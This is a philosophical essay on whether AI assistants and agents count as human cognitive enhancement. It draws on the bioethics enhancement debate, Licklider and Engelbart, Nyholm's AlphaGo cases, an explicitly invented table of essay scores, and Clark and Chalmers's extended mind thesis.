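# Intellectual Augmentation through AI and the Ethics of Human Enhancement

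## What counts as human enhancement

Human enhancement is the use of technology to make a person's body or mind work better than health requires, or to give them abilities that people normally lack. Ethicists have debated it for decades, nearly always focusing on changes to the body and brain, such as stimulants, cosmetic surgery, doping in sport, and the genetic selection of embryos. AI systems now improve people's intellectual work without changing their bodies, and it is not obvious whether this counts as enhancement or whether the same arguments should apply.

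Suppose two students have the same essay due in the morning. One takes Adderall, a stimulant prescribed for attention deficit disorder, and writes through the night. The other talks through her argument with an AI assistant, asks it for weak points and accepts its redraft of the clumsy paragraphs. Both hand in better essays than they would have written alone. The first student is a familiar example in the enhancement debate. *Enhancing Humans*, a briefing from the Hastings Center, an American bioethics institute, mentions students who take such drugs for exams and papers, and adds that the gains are modest and short-lived. The second is a newer example, and whether it belongs in the debate depends on what "enhancement" means.

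A language model is a computer program trained on an enormous body of text to predict how a passage continues. With further training, it can answer questions, write code and argue a case. An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a language model that its developer has trained to converse and follow requests. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools such as a web browser or a code editor to work through a task over many steps with little supervision. The second student could have given an agent the essay title and the reading list and left it to write the essay.

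### Four definitions

On the simplest definition, to enhance is to improve. Bostrom and Savulescu (2008), in *Human Enhancement Ethics*, show how much this includes. Shoes enhance feet, and a notepad enhances memory, since it hardly seems to matter whether a phone number is stored in a pocket or in the brain. Literacy also counts, because learning to read changes the nervous system just as a drug does, and often for longer. Bostrom and Savulescu conclude that a concept covering most of human life is too broad to organise a field of ethics. They add that this breadth is a problem only for people who object to a memory pill but not to a notepad, because they need to distinguish the two and explain why the distinction matters morally.

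A more exact version looks at one capacity at a time. Earp, Sandberg and colleagues (2014) call it the functional-augmentative approach in *When is diminishment a form of enhancement*. Under this approach, an intervention enhances memory, hearing or alertness if it makes that capacity do more of what it normally does. Researchers can measure the capacity before and after, but this doesn't settle whether the change is good for the person. *The ethics of human enhancement*, a survey of the debate, gives the example of someone who becomes extremely tall but doesn't necessarily have a better life.

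Most of the literature uses a narrower definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015), the term usually means a biomedical intervention that improves human form or functioning beyond what is needed to restore or sustain health. On this definition, whether a technology counts as an enhancement depends on how it is used. Surgery to strengthen an ankle is treatment for an injured cyclist but enhancement for one who wants an edge in the next race. Similarly, Adderall is treatment for a student with ADHD but enhancement for a healthy classmate.

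Another approach defines enhancement as raising someone above what is normal in a population. This test and the test of going beyond health can classify the same intervention differently. Bostrom and Roache (2008) give two such cases in *Ethical Issues in Human Enhancement*, illustrated here on an IQ scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. A woman with an IQ of 130 develops a neurological disease and drops to 115, and a cure brings her back to 130. This is therapy by the health test but enhancement by the population test, because she ends up far above the norm. A man with no identifiable disease has always had an IQ of 70, and an intervention raises it to 85. This is enhancement by the health test but not by the population test, because he is still well below average. Bostrom and Roache add that any cut-off for "abnormal" on a bell curve, such as two standard deviations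 below the mean, is arbitrary.

Julian Savulescu, Anders Sandberg and Guy Kahane sought to define enhancement without relying on health or norms. Their welfarist account, first published in 2011, defines it as any change in a person's biology or psychology that makes a good life more likely in that person's circumstances. Earp and colleagues, who include all three, use the account to explain why reducing a capacity can be an enhancement, since more of it is not always better. Their examples include a soldier who takes a drug that dulls the emotional force of wartime memories, and concert performers who take beta blockers to calm their nerves. On the welfarist account, medical treatment is one kind of enhancement, and an enhancement can still be wrong all things considered, for instance because it would cause great injustice.

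The medical ethicist Hirsch (2025), in *Well-being and enhancement*, argues that defining enhancement by well-being moves the vagueness into the concept of well-being. Philosophers disagree about whether well-being consists in pleasure, in getting what one wants or in certain objective goods, and the account's defenders do not commit to any of these views. If well-being depends even partly on a person's own attitudes, nobody can tell whether an operation is an enhancement without asking the person who will have it. Hirsch also finds it counterintuitive to class therapies as a kind of enhancement, and thinks that telling patients an intervention is a medical treatment only if it adds to their subjective well-being would be confusing and unhelpful. She would keep well-being as a reason for or against an intervention but drop it as a definition. That seems right, because an ethical inquiry should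 find out whether the pill makes the student's life go better, and a definition that requires the answer in advance is poorly suited to sorting cases.

Erler and Müller's *AI as IA* gives the most useful definition for a subject that includes AI. It defines human enhancement as a technological intervention that improves some aspect of a person's functioning beyond the normal, or gives the person a capability that people normally lack. This definition excludes pure therapy and does not require a doctor's involvement. Adding the health test brings in the man who rises from 70 to 85. Human enhancement is then an intervention that improves functioning beyond what is normal or needed for health, or that adds a capability people normally lack. Cognitive enhancement concerns abilities such as memory, attention, reasoning and learning. Bodily enhancement, which most authors call biomedical, works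 by changing the body or brain, so a pill for better memory is both cognitive and bodily.

### Treatment and enhancement

In medicine, the line between treatment and enhancement helps determine what patients can claim from their doctors, what insurers must pay for and which research gets priority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three ways of drawing that line.

One way to distinguish treatment from enhancement is to defer to the medical profession. Treatment is then whatever professional standards of care endorse, and enhancement is whatever the profession declares outside its role. But historians and sociologists of medicine have documented how doctors turn new complaints into medical problems as their societies' values change, and doctors themselves disagree about what medicine is for. Professional conventions therefore give no principled reason to exclude any new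 intervention from medicine.

Normal-function accounts, which the philosopher Norman Daniels has defended, try to base the distinction between treatment and enhancement on biology. On these accounts, a healthy person can do what people of the same age and sex typically can, and treatment brings a patient back to that level. The standard comes from physiology and the patient's own history. The main difficulty is that much preventive medicine raises the body's resistance above its ordinary level before anything has gone wrong. This looks like enhancement on a normal-function account, but almost everyone regards it as a proper part of medicine. Ageing is also a difficulty. Bostrom and Roache consider an intervention that gives an 80-year-old the stamina and eyesight he had in his twenties, and find it as natural to call this therapy as enhancement.

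The most common approach defines treatment by disease. Treatment responds to a diagnosable disease, and enhancement works on healthy traits. Growth hormone is treatment for a child with a hormone deficiency, but enhancement for a child with normal hormone levels. This definition is simple and close to how many doctors behave, but new diagnoses are easy to invent. Cosmetic surgeons justify their work as relief for diagnosable psychological suffering. The President's Council on Bioethics, which advised George W. Bush, noted in a working paper that if health means complete physical, mental and social well-being, as the World Health Organization defines it, then almost any enhancement is therapeutic because it makes somebody happier. Even a firm diagnosis can produce an odd result. Hirsch describes two equally short boys who suffer the same bullying, but only one has a disease, because his height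 results from a hormonal disorder and the other boy's from his genes.

Some interventions are both therapy and enhancement. Laser eye surgery corrects short sight and can leave the patient with sharper vision than normal. Douglas (2013), in *Enhancement, Biomedical*, gives the example of Oscar Pistorius, a South African runner and amputee whose prosthetic legs restored his ability to run and arguably made him faster than he had been. The legs are therapy if judged by where he started and enhancement if judged by where he ended up. Erler and Müller sensibly accept a hybrid class of "therapeutic enhancements" for such cases. The distinction still separates clear cases despite this overlap. The student with the borrowed Adderall is a clear case of enhancement because she is healthy, has no diagnosis, and is doing something the profession does not endorse.

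### Vaccines, spectacles, a wheelchair and coffee

Vaccines are the standard problem for anyone who opposes enhancement as such. They sustain health, so they count as treatment under the health test. They also give the body an immunity it did not have, so Erler and Müller class the COVID-19 vaccines as therapeutic enhancements. The population test is also awkward to apply here, because immunity becomes the norm once nearly everybody has had a vaccine. Douglas considers stipulating that the primary aim of an enhancement must not be to prevent disease, but admits that this is ad hoc.

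The health question is easy to answer for glasses, because they correct a defect, usually only up to the normal level. But they also raise the question of where an intervention has to take place to count as enhancement. Bostrom and Roache describe a series that runs from laser surgery for poor vision through contact lenses, glasses and software that enlarges text on a screen to a personal assistant who handles the paperwork. Each helps with roughly the same problem, from a little further outside the body. The welfarist account has difficulty here too. Its defenders say that the means are irrelevant, yet their definition requires a change in a person's biology or psychology, and glasses don't change the eye. On a strict reading, laser surgery would therefore be an enhancement, but glasses with the same result would not.

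A powered wheelchair seems like treatment because it makes up for a disability, but it can also keep going after a walking person would tire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses whether manufacturers should therefore build such chairs to slow down and stop at the distance where a walking person would have to, so that their users gain no unnatural advantage. Nobody thinks they should, which is a strong argument against treating the normal range as a limit on what medicine may offer. The example also shows that it can make little sense to treat a person's functioning as one quantity, since the wheelchair user outlasts a walker on flat ground but is worse off at a flight of stairs.

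Coffee counts as enhancement by the health test, because it is a drug that acts on the brain and healthy people drink it to be more alert than they would otherwise be. It is harder to classify by the population test, since so many people drink it. Ethicists usually leave it out, and Hirsch reports that this is because "mild enhancers" such as coffee and strength training seem less controversial than psychoactive drugs, blood doping or cosmetic surgery. If that is the reason, the literature covers what people worry about, and its definitions were fitted to that scope afterwards.

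### Why the debate kept to medicine

Both camps in this debate focused on human biology. Bioconservatives hold that people should not substantially alter human biology or the human condition. The political theorist Francis Fukuyama, for instance, argues that genetic enhancement threatens what makes us human. Transhumanists want society to develop and offer enhancements in the same way, and for the same reasons, as medical treatments, and some look forward to descendants who are no longer human in the present sense. Almost nobody on either side objects to healing, so the bioconservative position depends on distinguishing treatment from enhancement, while the transhumanist position depends on it much less. People's sympathies also affect how they define enhancement, and much apparent disagreement about facts or values starts with these definitions. *The ethics of human enhancement* observes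 that opponents tend to define enhancement as something beyond the proper scope of medicine, while supporters lean towards the welfarist account, which defines it as something good for the person.

The restriction to biomedical means has several causes. The early literature grew out of medical ethics, and its practical questions were about what clinics should offer and insurers should fund. It followed the eugenics movement of the twentieth century, which tried to breed better people, and developed alongside doping scandals in sport and the troubled early years of gene therapy, all of which concern the body. There was also a conceptual motive. Bostrom and Roache argue that unless an enhancement must be internal to the person, every tool counts as one and the concept becomes indistinguishable from technology in general. They add that anyone who imposes this requirement must show that it captures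 something morally important. Many authors exclude means that are not disputed. The Hastings Center, for example, excludes private tutors and advanced classes as things people do "often and without real controversy".

None of this implies that enhancement must work through the body. Douglas also discusses non-biomedical enhancements, which work through institutions such as schools or external technologies such as computers, and remarks that most people find them acceptable. *Cognitive Enhancement* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2009) defines cognitive enhancement as any amplification or extension of the mind's core capacities that comes from improving "internal or external information processing systems", which includes both education and software. Bostrom and Sandberg wrote that computing had already done more than biology to increase people's ability to process information. Later philosophers have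 adopted their definition, including Gordon (2022) in *Cognitive enhancement and authenticity*.

Bostrom and Sandberg called drugs, gene therapy and implants "unconventional" means of enhancement, in contrast to schooling and computers, and thought they deserved special attention for four reasons. These methods are new, so there is little received wisdom about them. A cheap pill could have an enormous effect for its price compared with years of extra education. The methods are also controversial and fit badly into existing regulation, and they may have large consequences for society. These reasons distinguished biotechnology from computers in 2009, but they now apply at least as well to AI assistants, even though an assistant would ordinarily count as an external device.

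That means the second student could count as enhanced, but does not settle whether she does. Bostrom and Sandberg require an enhancement to improve core capacities such as memory or reasoning, not merely a narrow skill or a stock of knowledge. An assistant that finds the flaw in her argument may be extending her reasoning or reasoning in her place. Erler and Müller use the broader term "intellectual augmentation" for technological improvements in decisions and mental performance, whether or not the person's own functioning has changed.

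## Tools, intellectual augmentation and enhancement

The idea of improving people's thinking with computers was already well developed by the early 1960s, when a computer filled a room and served many users in turn. Around that time, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider and the engineer Douglas Engelbart each proposed a way to divide the work of thinking between person and machine.

### Licklider and Engelbart

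In 1957 Licklider recorded what he did during the hours he regarded as work, though he admitted that he was the only subject. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. For example, he had to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech against background noise, each of which measured the noise differently. After several hours of making the figures comparable, he saw the answer in a few seconds. He also found, to his embarrassment, that he often chose what to work on by how much clerical work it needed.

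In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) proposed a close partnership between people and computers, which he compared to that between the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while the computer would search, calculate, plot graphs and test models. He contrasted this with two other arrangements. In the "mechanically extended man", the operator supplies all the initiative and direction, and the machine merely extends an arm or an eye. In the "humanly extended machine", engineers have tried and failed to automate the whole job, so people do whatever is left over.

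Licklider expected the partnership to be temporary, because he thought machines might eventually outdo the brain at most of what it does. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. On that estimate, Licklider allowed about five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen might be ten or 500. He imagined computers finding flaws in a person's reasoning, but he left forming hypotheses to people. AI assistants can now do some of that work too, such as proposing the thesis of an essay.

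*Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962), a report for the US Air Force, defined augmenting the intellect as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and find solutions. Its main illustration is an architect designing a building on a steep hillside, using a screen three feet wide. He chooses the shape of the building, and a computer that Engelbart calls the "clerk" calculates the consequences. The architect enters floors and walls, and the clerk redraws the scene from any angle. When he asks about glare, the clerk calculates that one window will reflect sunlight onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings.

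Engelbart listed four means of augmentation: artifacts (physical objects, including computers), language, methods of working, and the training people need to use the other three. He also divided mental work into processes that happen entirely within the person, processes that happen entirely within the artifact, and composite processes that combine the two. For example, a manager can plan a one-paragraph memo in her head and needs a machine only to type and distribute it. For a long memo she makes notes and successive drafts, so even the planning becomes composite.

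Engelbart at first rejected the phrase "intelligence amplification", which he credited to W. Ross Ashby, because he hoped to match existing human intelligence better to its problems rather than make people more intelligent. He later accepted it on the understanding that native intelligence stays the same. On his account, the amplified intelligence belongs to the whole system of a person and the artifacts, language and methods that the person has learned to use.

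That claim is about a system, whereas the ethical debate understands enhancement as something that happens to a person. Someone could therefore accept everything in Engelbart's report and still deny that the architect has been enhanced. The report is also compatible with the opposite view, because training is one of its four means of augmentation, and training changes people. Ten years of working with the clerk may make an architect better or worse at working without it when it breaks down.

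### Enhancements and mere tools

Erler and Müller distinguish enhancements from tools by how the improvement comes about. An enhancement in the full sense produces a better result by altering the person's physical or cognitive functioning, while a mere tool produces one without altering it. When someone uses a calculator for a difficult multiplication, the calculator does the mathematics, and the person's mathematical ability stays the same.

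Many people speak more loosely. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre in Cambridge, describes calculators as boosting "our mathematical skills", in the same sentence as running shoes and binoculars. But the study of cognitive artifacts, the objects people design to aid mental processes, offers support for the stricter usage. In *Cognitive Artifacts*, Giardino (2025) reports a view she traces to Edwin Hutchins, that a shopping list leaves the shopper's memory unchanged and lets her do a memory task with different skills. She contrasts this with the extended mind thesis, which holds that an object outside the body can be part of a person's mind if it plays the right role. If that thesis is true of the calculator, it is much harder to distinguish altering a person from supplying a tool.

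Erler and Müller's definition of enhancement includes giving people capabilities that people normally lack. Hardly anyone can multiply 1,237 by 456 in their head within a few seconds, but anyone with a calculator can get the answer that fast. Without the further requirement of altered functioning, a calculator would count as an enhancement, and so would a search engine or a telephone directory.

Erler and Müller count an improvement as intellectual augmentation whether or not it alters the person's functioning. If it does, they also call it an enhancement, and otherwise it is "simply" augmentation. They suspect that most near-term uses of AI to improve decisions will be simple augmentation. They wrote before the release of ChatGPT, and their examples are voice assistants such as Siri, diagnostic software for doctors, and automated financial advisers. If diagnostic software flags a rare disease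 that a doctor would have missed, it augments her by improving her decision, but it enhances her only if it also changes her own clinical judgement.

They add two distinctions about the effects. Broad augmentation improves a general capacity such as memory or intelligence, while narrow augmentation improves something more specific, such as clinical judgement. Effects can also be direct or indirect. They illustrate this with two brain-computer interfaces (devices that connect a person's brain to a computer), both of which count as augmenting attention. One uses electrical stimulation to make the wearer better at focusing, which is a direct effect. The other detects when her attention has wandered and alerts her, which is an indirect effect.

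The stimulating device clearly alters the wearer's functioning. The alerting device is harder to classify, because it detects the distraction but the wearer does the refocusing. If after some months she catches herself drifting without the alert, her functioning has plainly changed. Commercial devices already aim at something like this. Erler and Müller describe a headband from the company BrainCo, tried in some Chinese schools, that measures pupils' brain activity and reports their attention levels to their teachers. The company says the data can also help it design games that train sustained attention, though others have questioned this claim.

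An AI assistant is hard to place on the scale from broad to narrow. It can help with tasks as different as writing an essay, filing a tax return and identifying a rash, but any change in the user's own abilities may be narrow or nonexistent. A student who gets help with everything might improve only at writing requests to the assistant.

These classifications affect which objections apply. Erler and Müller think simple augmentation is more open to the complaints that it is inauthentic and that it lets people's abilities decline. True enhancements are more likely to raise worries about safety, because changing how someone functions may require an invasive procedure. They are also more likely to threaten cognitive liberty, the claimed right to alter one's own mind and to refuse to have it altered.

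### The man who placed AlphaGo's stones

In March 2016, the Go champion Lee Sedol lost four games out of five to AlphaGo, a program built by the AI company DeepMind. AlphaGo could not move the stones itself, so a DeepMind employee sat opposite Lee and put them where the program indicated. In a sense, this man went through the motions of beating one of the best players in the world. The philosopher Sven Nyholm uses his case to test the boundary between tools and enhancements, asking whether AI had enhanced him.

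Scientific American's *AI Computer Wins First Match against Master Go Champion* (2016) identifies the man who moved the stones for the computer as Aja Huang, DeepMind's lead programmer, who almost certainly knew the game. For the sake of argument, Nyholm instead imagines a man who has at best a vague idea of the rules and doesn't understand the strategy behind any move. This imaginary man is a good example of what Licklider meant by a humanly extended machine, because the engineers had automated everything except his task of moving the stones.

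In Nyholm's second version, the man secretly receives AlphaGo's moves through a tiny earpiece, and Lee thinks he has met a stronger human player. The man now appears to everyone in the room to have greatly enhanced abilities. But the two versions differ only in what the onlookers know, and that can't have made him any better at Go.

The third case adapts the Chinese room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a book of instructions for combining Chinese characters. People post messages in Chinese through a slot, and he follows the book to produce replies so good that they take him for a native speaker. Searle argued that a computer following a program, like the man, understands nothing. Nyholm replaces the book with a program like ChatGPT. The man types in each message, then prints and posts the output, which lets him keep up a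 correspondence in a language he can't read.

Nyholm offers four ways of understanding what AI does in cases like these:

1. It extends an individual's mind and thereby enhances that person's cognitive abilities, provided that it doesn't operate too independently of the person.
2. It enables an individual to behave as if he had enhanced abilities, which makes him "artificially intelligent" in certain respects.
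3. It extends the collective mind of an organised group, and so enhances the group.
4. It enables a group to behave as if the group or its members had enhanced abilities.

The phrase "artificially intelligent" in the second reading draws on two older ideas about machines. Alan Turing proposed asking whether a machine can convincingly imitate thinking instead of whether it can think. The philosopher Luciano Floridi holds that AI systems achieve goals without needing any intelligence. The man with the earpiece fits both descriptions, because he convincingly imitates a Go master and wins without any of the skill Lee needs.

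The group readings resemble a familiar reply to Searle, that the man doesn't understand Chinese but the system of man and book does. They also resemble Engelbart's view that the amplified intelligence belongs to the system. Nyholm finds it easier to accept that AI boosts the abilities of a group than those of an individual. He borrows the philosopher Christian List's idea that a group's intelligence is already distinct from the natural intelligence of any one member, so adding AI crosses no clear line between natural and artificial intelligence. He leaves open what follows from this.

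He is more definite about individuals. Acting as if one were more intelligent is only a quasi-enhancement, which he calls an "artificial cognitive enhancement". For a genuine enhancement, the AI would have to be part of the person's extended mind, and the person would have to deserve credit for the joint result. He considers a simpler test, on which any technology that leads to better results enhances its user, but thinks it may rely too much on outward behaviour.

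That verdict seems right about the man at the Go board. The condition about credit is less convincing as a general test of enhancement, since a stimulant alters a student's functioning whether or not she deserves praise for her essay. The cases are also extreme, because the man contributes no thought about Go or about the Chinese messages. The student who discussed her essay with an AI assistant had written the argument herself and could reject the assistant's suggestions. She falls somewhere between the man with the earpiece and a student who works alone, but Nyholm's cases don't show where. One obvious way to find out more is to consider what happens when the AI is taken away, since the man would lose if his earpiece fell out in the middle of a game.

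### With the technology, without it and afterwards

Educational psychologists have had terms for this comparison for decades. In *Partners in Cognition*, Salomon, Perkins and Globerson distinguish effects *with* a technology, which occur while a person is using it, from effects *of* a technology, which remain when the person works without it. They argue that both depend on how mindfully the person uses the technology. *Novel Constructivist Learning Environments and Novel Technologies* illustrates the difference with a pianist who keeps better rhythm while a metronome is ticking but may or may not do so after it is switched off.

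David Krakauer, the president of the Santa Fe Institute, distinguishes two kinds of tool in Nautilus' *Will A.I. Harm Us?* (2016). He calls the abacus a complementary artifact because expert users form a working mental model of it and can then do without the object. He calls the mechanical calculator and satellite navigation competitive artifacts because people who lose them are no better at the task than before they used them. In an article for the IEET, a technology think tank, the philosopher John Danaher explains that users can't see how a calculator reaches its answer, so they have no method to reproduce in their minds.

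Krakauer puts machine-learning systems in the competitive group. That classification is too broad for an AI assistant, which can leave out its method or explain it step by step, depending on what the user asks for. It makes more sense to classify particular uses of an assistant than the assistant itself.

The scores in the table are invented to make the possibilities easier to compare. In each row, a student takes three equally difficult essay-writing tests, each marked out of 100. She takes the first before using any technology, the second with its help, and the third without it some weeks later. The first three rows show different ways her use of an AI assistant might turn out, and the last shows her use of a stimulant.

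| Invented case | Unaided, before | Aided | Unaided, after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI assistant, no lasting change | 60 | 85 | 60 |
| AI assistant, lasting gain | 60 | 85 | 70 |
| AI assistant, lasting loss | 60 | 85 | 50 |
| Stimulant | 60 | 64 | 60 |

People score 25 points higher with the assistant in every case. Having used it leaves their unaided scores unchanged in the first row, ten points higher in the second and ten points lower in the third. The first row matches Krakauer's example of the calculator, and the second matches his example of the abacus. The third matches the loss of abilities that Erler and Müller discuss, in which people who hand over a kind of reasoning get too little practice at it. Experiments are needed to find out which pattern is most common among people who use AI. The stimulant adds four points while it lasts and has no effect afterwards, which is consistent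 with the modest, short-lived gains that the Hastings Center attributes to such drugs.

If only lasting improvement counts as enhancement, then a healthy student on Adderall, a standard example of cognitive enhancement, is not enhanced. The stimulant's after-score is 60, the same as the assistant's in the first row. By this definition, the student in the second row is enhanced because the AI tutor leaves them ten points better, while the student in the first row merely had a good tool. Anyone who accepts the definition also has to say that much of the literature on enhancement drugs was about something else.

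Looking only at the aided score doesn't help either, because every row then shows an improvement, and the assistant improves the essay more than six times as much as the drug does. By this test, the calculator would also count as an enhancement, and so would the earpiece, since the man wearing it would have an excellent aided score at Go. So neither the size of the improvement nor its persistence is a reason to classify the stimulant and the AI assistant differently.

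They do differ, at least in the clear cases, in how the extra points come about while the technology is in use. The student on the stimulant is more alert, but she still thinks of every argument and writes every sentence. In Engelbart's terms, processes within the person produce the essay, and the drug has changed how well some of those processes run. The student with the assistant gets some of her 25 points from processes within the artifact. The altered-functioning requirement picks out this difference, and the alteration can be temporary. This difference may not be the only one that matters, since only the drug acts inside the body, but it is the one that explains why the calculator seemed like a mere tool.

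The scores measure only the quality of the essay, so they can't show this difference or what caused a change between the first test and the last. A rise from 60 to 70 might come from the assistant, from writing another essay or from a good lecture in between, and separating these would require a comparison group that had the practice and the lecture without the AI. A single mark also can't show whether the student has become better at reasoning in general or has only learned how to structure an essay of this type.

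The numbers also don't show which score should count. An employer whose staff always have an assistant open may reasonably care about the 85, while an examiner who wants to know what a student has learned will care about the last column. Whether the fall to 50 is a serious loss depends on the ability. Few people mind becoming slow at long division, but it would be more serious if a judge could no longer follow a legal argument without help.

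Two students can even have the same scores in all three columns, going from 60 to 85 and back to 60, when they have used the assistant very differently. One asks for objections, thinks about each and rewrites her own argument, while the other asks for a finished essay and hands it in. On Erler and Müller's scheme, the second student has only used a tool. The first may have reasoned better than usual during the conversation, much as the student on the stimulant concentrated better until it wore off. Finding out whether she did would require looking at how she and the assistant produced the essay.

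## Whether an AI system can be part of a person's mind

Erler and Müller separate enhancements from tools by asking whether the person's own functioning has changed, which assumes that we can tell where a person's functioning stops. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers think most people draw that boundary too narrowly, and their extended mind thesis holds that a notebook can be part of someone's memory. If an AI assistant can be part of someone's reasoning in the same way, then the student who talks her essay through with one may herself be reasoning better, which would make the assistant an enhancement and not just a tool.

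### Otto's notebook and Inga's memory

*The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) starts from the video game Tetris, in which players rotate falling shapes to fit them into gaps. A player can rotate a shape in her imagination, which takes about 1,000 milliseconds for a quarter turn, or press a button that rotates it on the screen, which takes about 300, including the time to choose the button. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio, who made these estimates, found that players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, not only to position it. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the button does. The implant's work seems to be part of the player's thinking. The button does the same work outside the skull, and excluding that work from her thinking only because of where it happens would assume what is in dispute.

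"The Extended Mind," by Andy Clark and David Chalmers, argues that when part of the world does something we would readily call thinking if it happened in the head, it is part of the person's thinking. Philosophers call this general rule the parity principle, and the ethicist Neil Levy has since proposed a moral counterpart.

Clark and Chalmers argue that beliefs, and not only processes such as turning shapes, can extend outside the brain. They compare two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He looks up the address in it and walks to 53rd Street too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it, and Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto likewise believed it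 before he opened his notebook.

The argument relies on functionalism, the view that something is a mental state because of the role it plays, not what it is made of. On this view, a belief about an address is whatever is available when needed and, combined with a wish to see the exhibition, leads a person to the right street. Otto's notebook entry plays that role. A critic could say that Otto believes only that the address is in the notebook, and learns the address when he looks. Clark and Chalmers reply that this adds a step to the explanation of almost everything Otto does without making any of it clearer. They also imagine a twin with an identical brain who once wrote down 51st Street by mistake. The twin walks to 51st Street, so on their account he and Otto have different beliefs even though nothing inside their heads is different.

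Clark and Chalmers call differences like those between Otto's notebook and Inga's memory shallow. Otto could lose his notebook, but Inga could also drink too much and forget. Otto has to read the address, but the cyborg in the film The Terminator also sees his memories displayed in front of him, and they still seem to be memories.

They don't think that every object a person consults is part of her mind. Three features of Otto's case matter most:

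- **Reliable availability.** The notebook is a constant in Otto's life, and he rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant.
- **Easy access.** He can get at the information without difficulty.
- **Automatic endorsement.** He accepts what he finds without further thought.

Clark and Chalmers also mention a fourth feature, that Otto consciously accepted the information in the past and wrote it down for that reason. They are unsure whether belief requires this, since people may pick up some beliefs subliminally. The thesis applies less clearly as these features disappear, and in 1998 they thought the Internet would probably fail on several counts for most people. According to a footnote, their names are listed in order of how strongly they believed the thesis, with Clark first.

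### Causes and parts

Adams and Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a joke that Clark would have to say a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. They accuse him of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", which means inferring that something is part of a person's thinking because it interacts closely with that thinking. A student's breakfast affects how well she reasons, but it isn't part of her reasoning. According to *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy* (Piredda, 2017), which defends the extended mind thesis, Adams and Aizawa accept that minds could in principle extend beyond the body but deny that any actually do. They also complain that the thesis's supporters have no criterion for what makes a process cognitive.

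Clark replies in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* that the same joke could be made about the brain. A single neuron in the visual system doesn't think, even when it is connected to other neurons and is part of something that does. Likewise, Otto's notebook doesn't have to believe anything to be part of his memory, because Otto is the one who believes.

That answers the joke, but it doesn't give a way to tell a part from a mere cause. Biempica (2026), in *Operationalizing Extended Cognition in Human–AI Systems*, uses a test called mutual manipulability. Roughly, a component belongs to a process if changing either one changes the other. Porridge fails because the student's reasoning has no effect on it. An AI assistant passes easily because what it writes depends on what she has just argued. But a friend talking with her passes too, so the test seems better at detecting a conversation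 than at showing whose thinking it is.

In *Cognitive Spread*, Zed Adams (not Fred Adams) and Maher see no fallacy in the main argument for the thesis. They add the condition that the system as a whole must take responsibility for the meaning of what it produces. A student who defends each sentence of her essay as her own view comes closer to meeting this condition than one who blames the chatbot when a sentence turns out to be false.

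Calling a pencil part of a student's mind sounds odd because a pencil does so little by itself. A language model can produce an argument, which would certainly count as thinking if it happened in the student's head, so the parity principle applies more readily to the model than to the pencil. But the model does so much of the reasoning that it is less obvious why the thinking should count as the student's.

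### Notes, drafts and a day's work

The closest present-day equivalent of Otto's notebook is an assistant that retrieves a person's own notes. Such assistants usually rely on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up relevant passages and gives them to a language model along with the question. Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, used this technique to build Digital Andy, a chatbot that answers questions from Clark's published work. They divided 58 of his publications into 7,931 paragraphs and had a separate model convert each paragraph into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. When someone asks a question, the program converts it into numbers in the same way, finds the 20 paragraphs whose numbers are closest and passes them to the language model. Smart and colleagues concluded that the external store didn't make Digital Andy itself an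 extended system. This leaves open whether such a system could extend its user's mind.

Suppose a historian has used an assistant like this for years, with her own notes in place of Clark's books. It is always on her phone, it answers in seconds, and she acts on the answers. She also meets the doubtful fourth condition, because she wrote the notes. But Otto rereads his own words in his notebook, whereas the assistant composes a new answer each time and may include something from its training that she never accepted. It makes sense to count the notes as part of her memory and the model as her way of retrieving them. A sentence in the answer that has no basis in the notes isn't something she already believed.

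An AI assistant that drafts prose is less convincing as a store of a person's beliefs, because she has not yet read what it writes. Clark and Chalmers raise a similar puzzle when they ask whether a person believes what is on the page in front of her before she reads it. Their Tetris argument fits drafting better because it concerns processes rather than beliefs. They also describe a philosopher who thinks best by writing and develops her ideas as she goes. Someone who asks for a paragraph, sees from it what she doesn't mean and rewrites it is using the draft to find something out, much as the Tetris player does by pressing a button to rotate a piece. The comparison doesn't hold if she pastes the paragraph in without reading it.

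An agent that works alone for a day is the hardest case for the extended mind thesis. Clark and Chalmers contrast things that are "in the loop", shaping what a person does here and now, with things at the far end of a long chain of causes. A user who gives an agent a research question at nine and collects a report at five has been out of the loop for eight hours. Clark and Chalmers also allow that a secretary, an accountant or a collaborator might hold some of a person's beliefs, given enough trust and reliance. An agent that had managed someone's calendar for years might qualify on that basis, since she would treat its record of her appointments as Otto treats his notebook. The research report is different, because it contains conclusions that the user had never held or helped reach.

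### Systems that work independently

*AI Extenders*, by Hernández-Orallo and Vold, gives a general reason for this ranking. It places uses of AI on a continuum. At one end a person hands the task over entirely, and at the other she learns the method and no longer needs the machine. An AI extender lies in between, so closely coupled to the person that it works as one of her own cognitive resources. Translation can fall anywhere on the continuum. A program that translates a whole novel while the user sleeps has taken over the task, and a reader who studies the result may learn some turns of phrase. A user who knows a little of both languages can also work through the text with the program, correct its mistakes, and produce a better translation than either could alone. Hernández-Orallo and Vold consider the program's lack of autonomy, meaning that it doesn't carry out the task by itself, "crucial"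 to calling this extension rather than collaboration.

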